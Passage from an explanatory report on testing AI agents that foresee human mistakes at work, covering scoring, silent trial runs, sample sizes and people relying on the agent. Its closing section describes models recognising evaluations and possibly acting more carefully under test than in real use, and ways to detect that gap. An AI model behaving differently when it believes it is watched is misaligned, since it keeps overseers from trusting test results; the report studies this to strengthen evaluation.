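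Both systems anticipate mistakes only about a second ahead, based on a hand movement that has already begun. In Eva's case, that would be like an agent noticing the command she has typed but missing the phone call that distracted her.

*PROVIA* (2026) detects mistakes in first-person video after they begin, so it tests reaction rather than anticipation. Its scoring method, which measures how many mistakes a system finds within a set limit on false alarms, would still suit Eva's workplace. With a limit of one false alarm per ten minutes of correct work, PROVIA found 15% of the mistakes in a set of cooking recordings. Eva's team could set its own limit, such as one needless question per person per week, and compare agents at that limit.

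### Checking the test against experience and incidents

The designer should first give the logs to new staff and experienced administrators, with the same cuts and questions that the agents get. If the experienced staff are no better than the new staff at telling mistakes from safe twins, the logs probably lack the signs that people use at work. Some participants should come from other companies, so that knowledge of the local window names isn't mistaken for foresight.

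Checking scores against real incidents is harder, because a successful warning prevents the mistake that would have proved it right. Mokhtar and colleagues dealt with this in the puzzle study by measuring their system's accuracy only on sessions without early warnings. A company could similarly run an agent silently for a few months, recording the warnings it would have given. Researchers could then compare those unsent warnings with the mistakes people went on to make. The company would have to keep its existing safeguards on during this period, because otherwise it would knowingly let avoidable losses happen.

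If several agents observe the same work without giving warnings, the ones with higher test scores should foresee more of the real mistakes. Showing that warnings prevent losses requires a randomised trial, and the sample-size formula for crash studies applies. If one person in 50 loses data each year by running a command in the wrong database, detecting a 25% reduction takes about 11,000 people in each group. The trial can be smaller if it counts every such command, including those that people quickly undo. If each person makes this slip once every two years on average, about 440 people per group would be enough.

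### Mistakes without visible signs

Errors outside traffic may have fewer visible warning signs. Someone who misremembers a number gives no sign of the error before typing it. Zhao and colleagues kept a candidate video only if two models both classified the accident as predictable, avoidable, unintentional and visible to a fixed camera. This removed about 70% of the candidates, though some failed for reasons other than a lack of warning signs.

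A test can cover only mistakes that give some warning sign, so its designer should report how many incidents were left out. If 30% of a company's incidents had warning signs and an agent foresaw 85% of those, it would foresee only about a quarter of all incidents.

Computer logs can show habits that short video clips miss. An agent with several months of logs could see that someone never checks which window is active. For some precursors, it is better to remove them than to have an agent watch for them. For example, two identical windows are a hazard for anyone using them, and colouring the live one red may prevent more mistakes than an agent would.

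### People who rely on the agent

Eva may check less carefully once she knows that an agent is watching. In the block-stacking study, people became more cautious and sometimes paused to think after a warning. But each person took part for only 15 to 20 minutes, so the study gives little evidence of how people would behave after six months. Drivers in the simulator study braked later when an automated system was switched on, which is a reason for concern.

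The amount of extra carelessness that would cancel the agent's benefit depends on how often people heed its warnings. If the agent catches 85% of Eva's mistakes and she always listens, 15% get through, so she would have to make nearly seven times as many mistakes to end up worse off. If she ignores half the warnings, 57.5% get through, and 1.7 times as many mistakes would be enough. False alarms make that outcome more likely because people heed fewer warnings once they have learned to distrust them. A company can test whether people have become more careless by switching the agent off for randomly chosen weeks and checking whether they make more mistakes than they did before it arrived.

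### Models that recognise a test

An agent that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be at work. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites a study in which the best models ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one up to 83% of the time, and up to 95% for agent tasks. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), all six models tested had internal activity that distinguished test transcripts from real ones. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model's output so often stated that it was being tested.

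Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found little effect on behaviour when models said they were being tested, and another in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. Neither finding concerns warnings about other people's mistakes, so a designer can't assume the effect on such warnings is small.

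Real logs with the names changed are less likely to look like a test than invented logs. Researchers can also check how often a model mentions being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this rate in safety tests and in ordinary use. A much higher rate in the tests suggests that they look artificial, but the report warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Researchers can compare the agent's behaviour in the test and at work instead of relying on what the model says. During the silent run, they can pick out real deletions that closely resemble the safe twins and count the agent's unsent warnings. If the agent would have warned about 5% of these deletions, compared with 25% of the twins in the test, the test result doesn't describe how it behaves at work.
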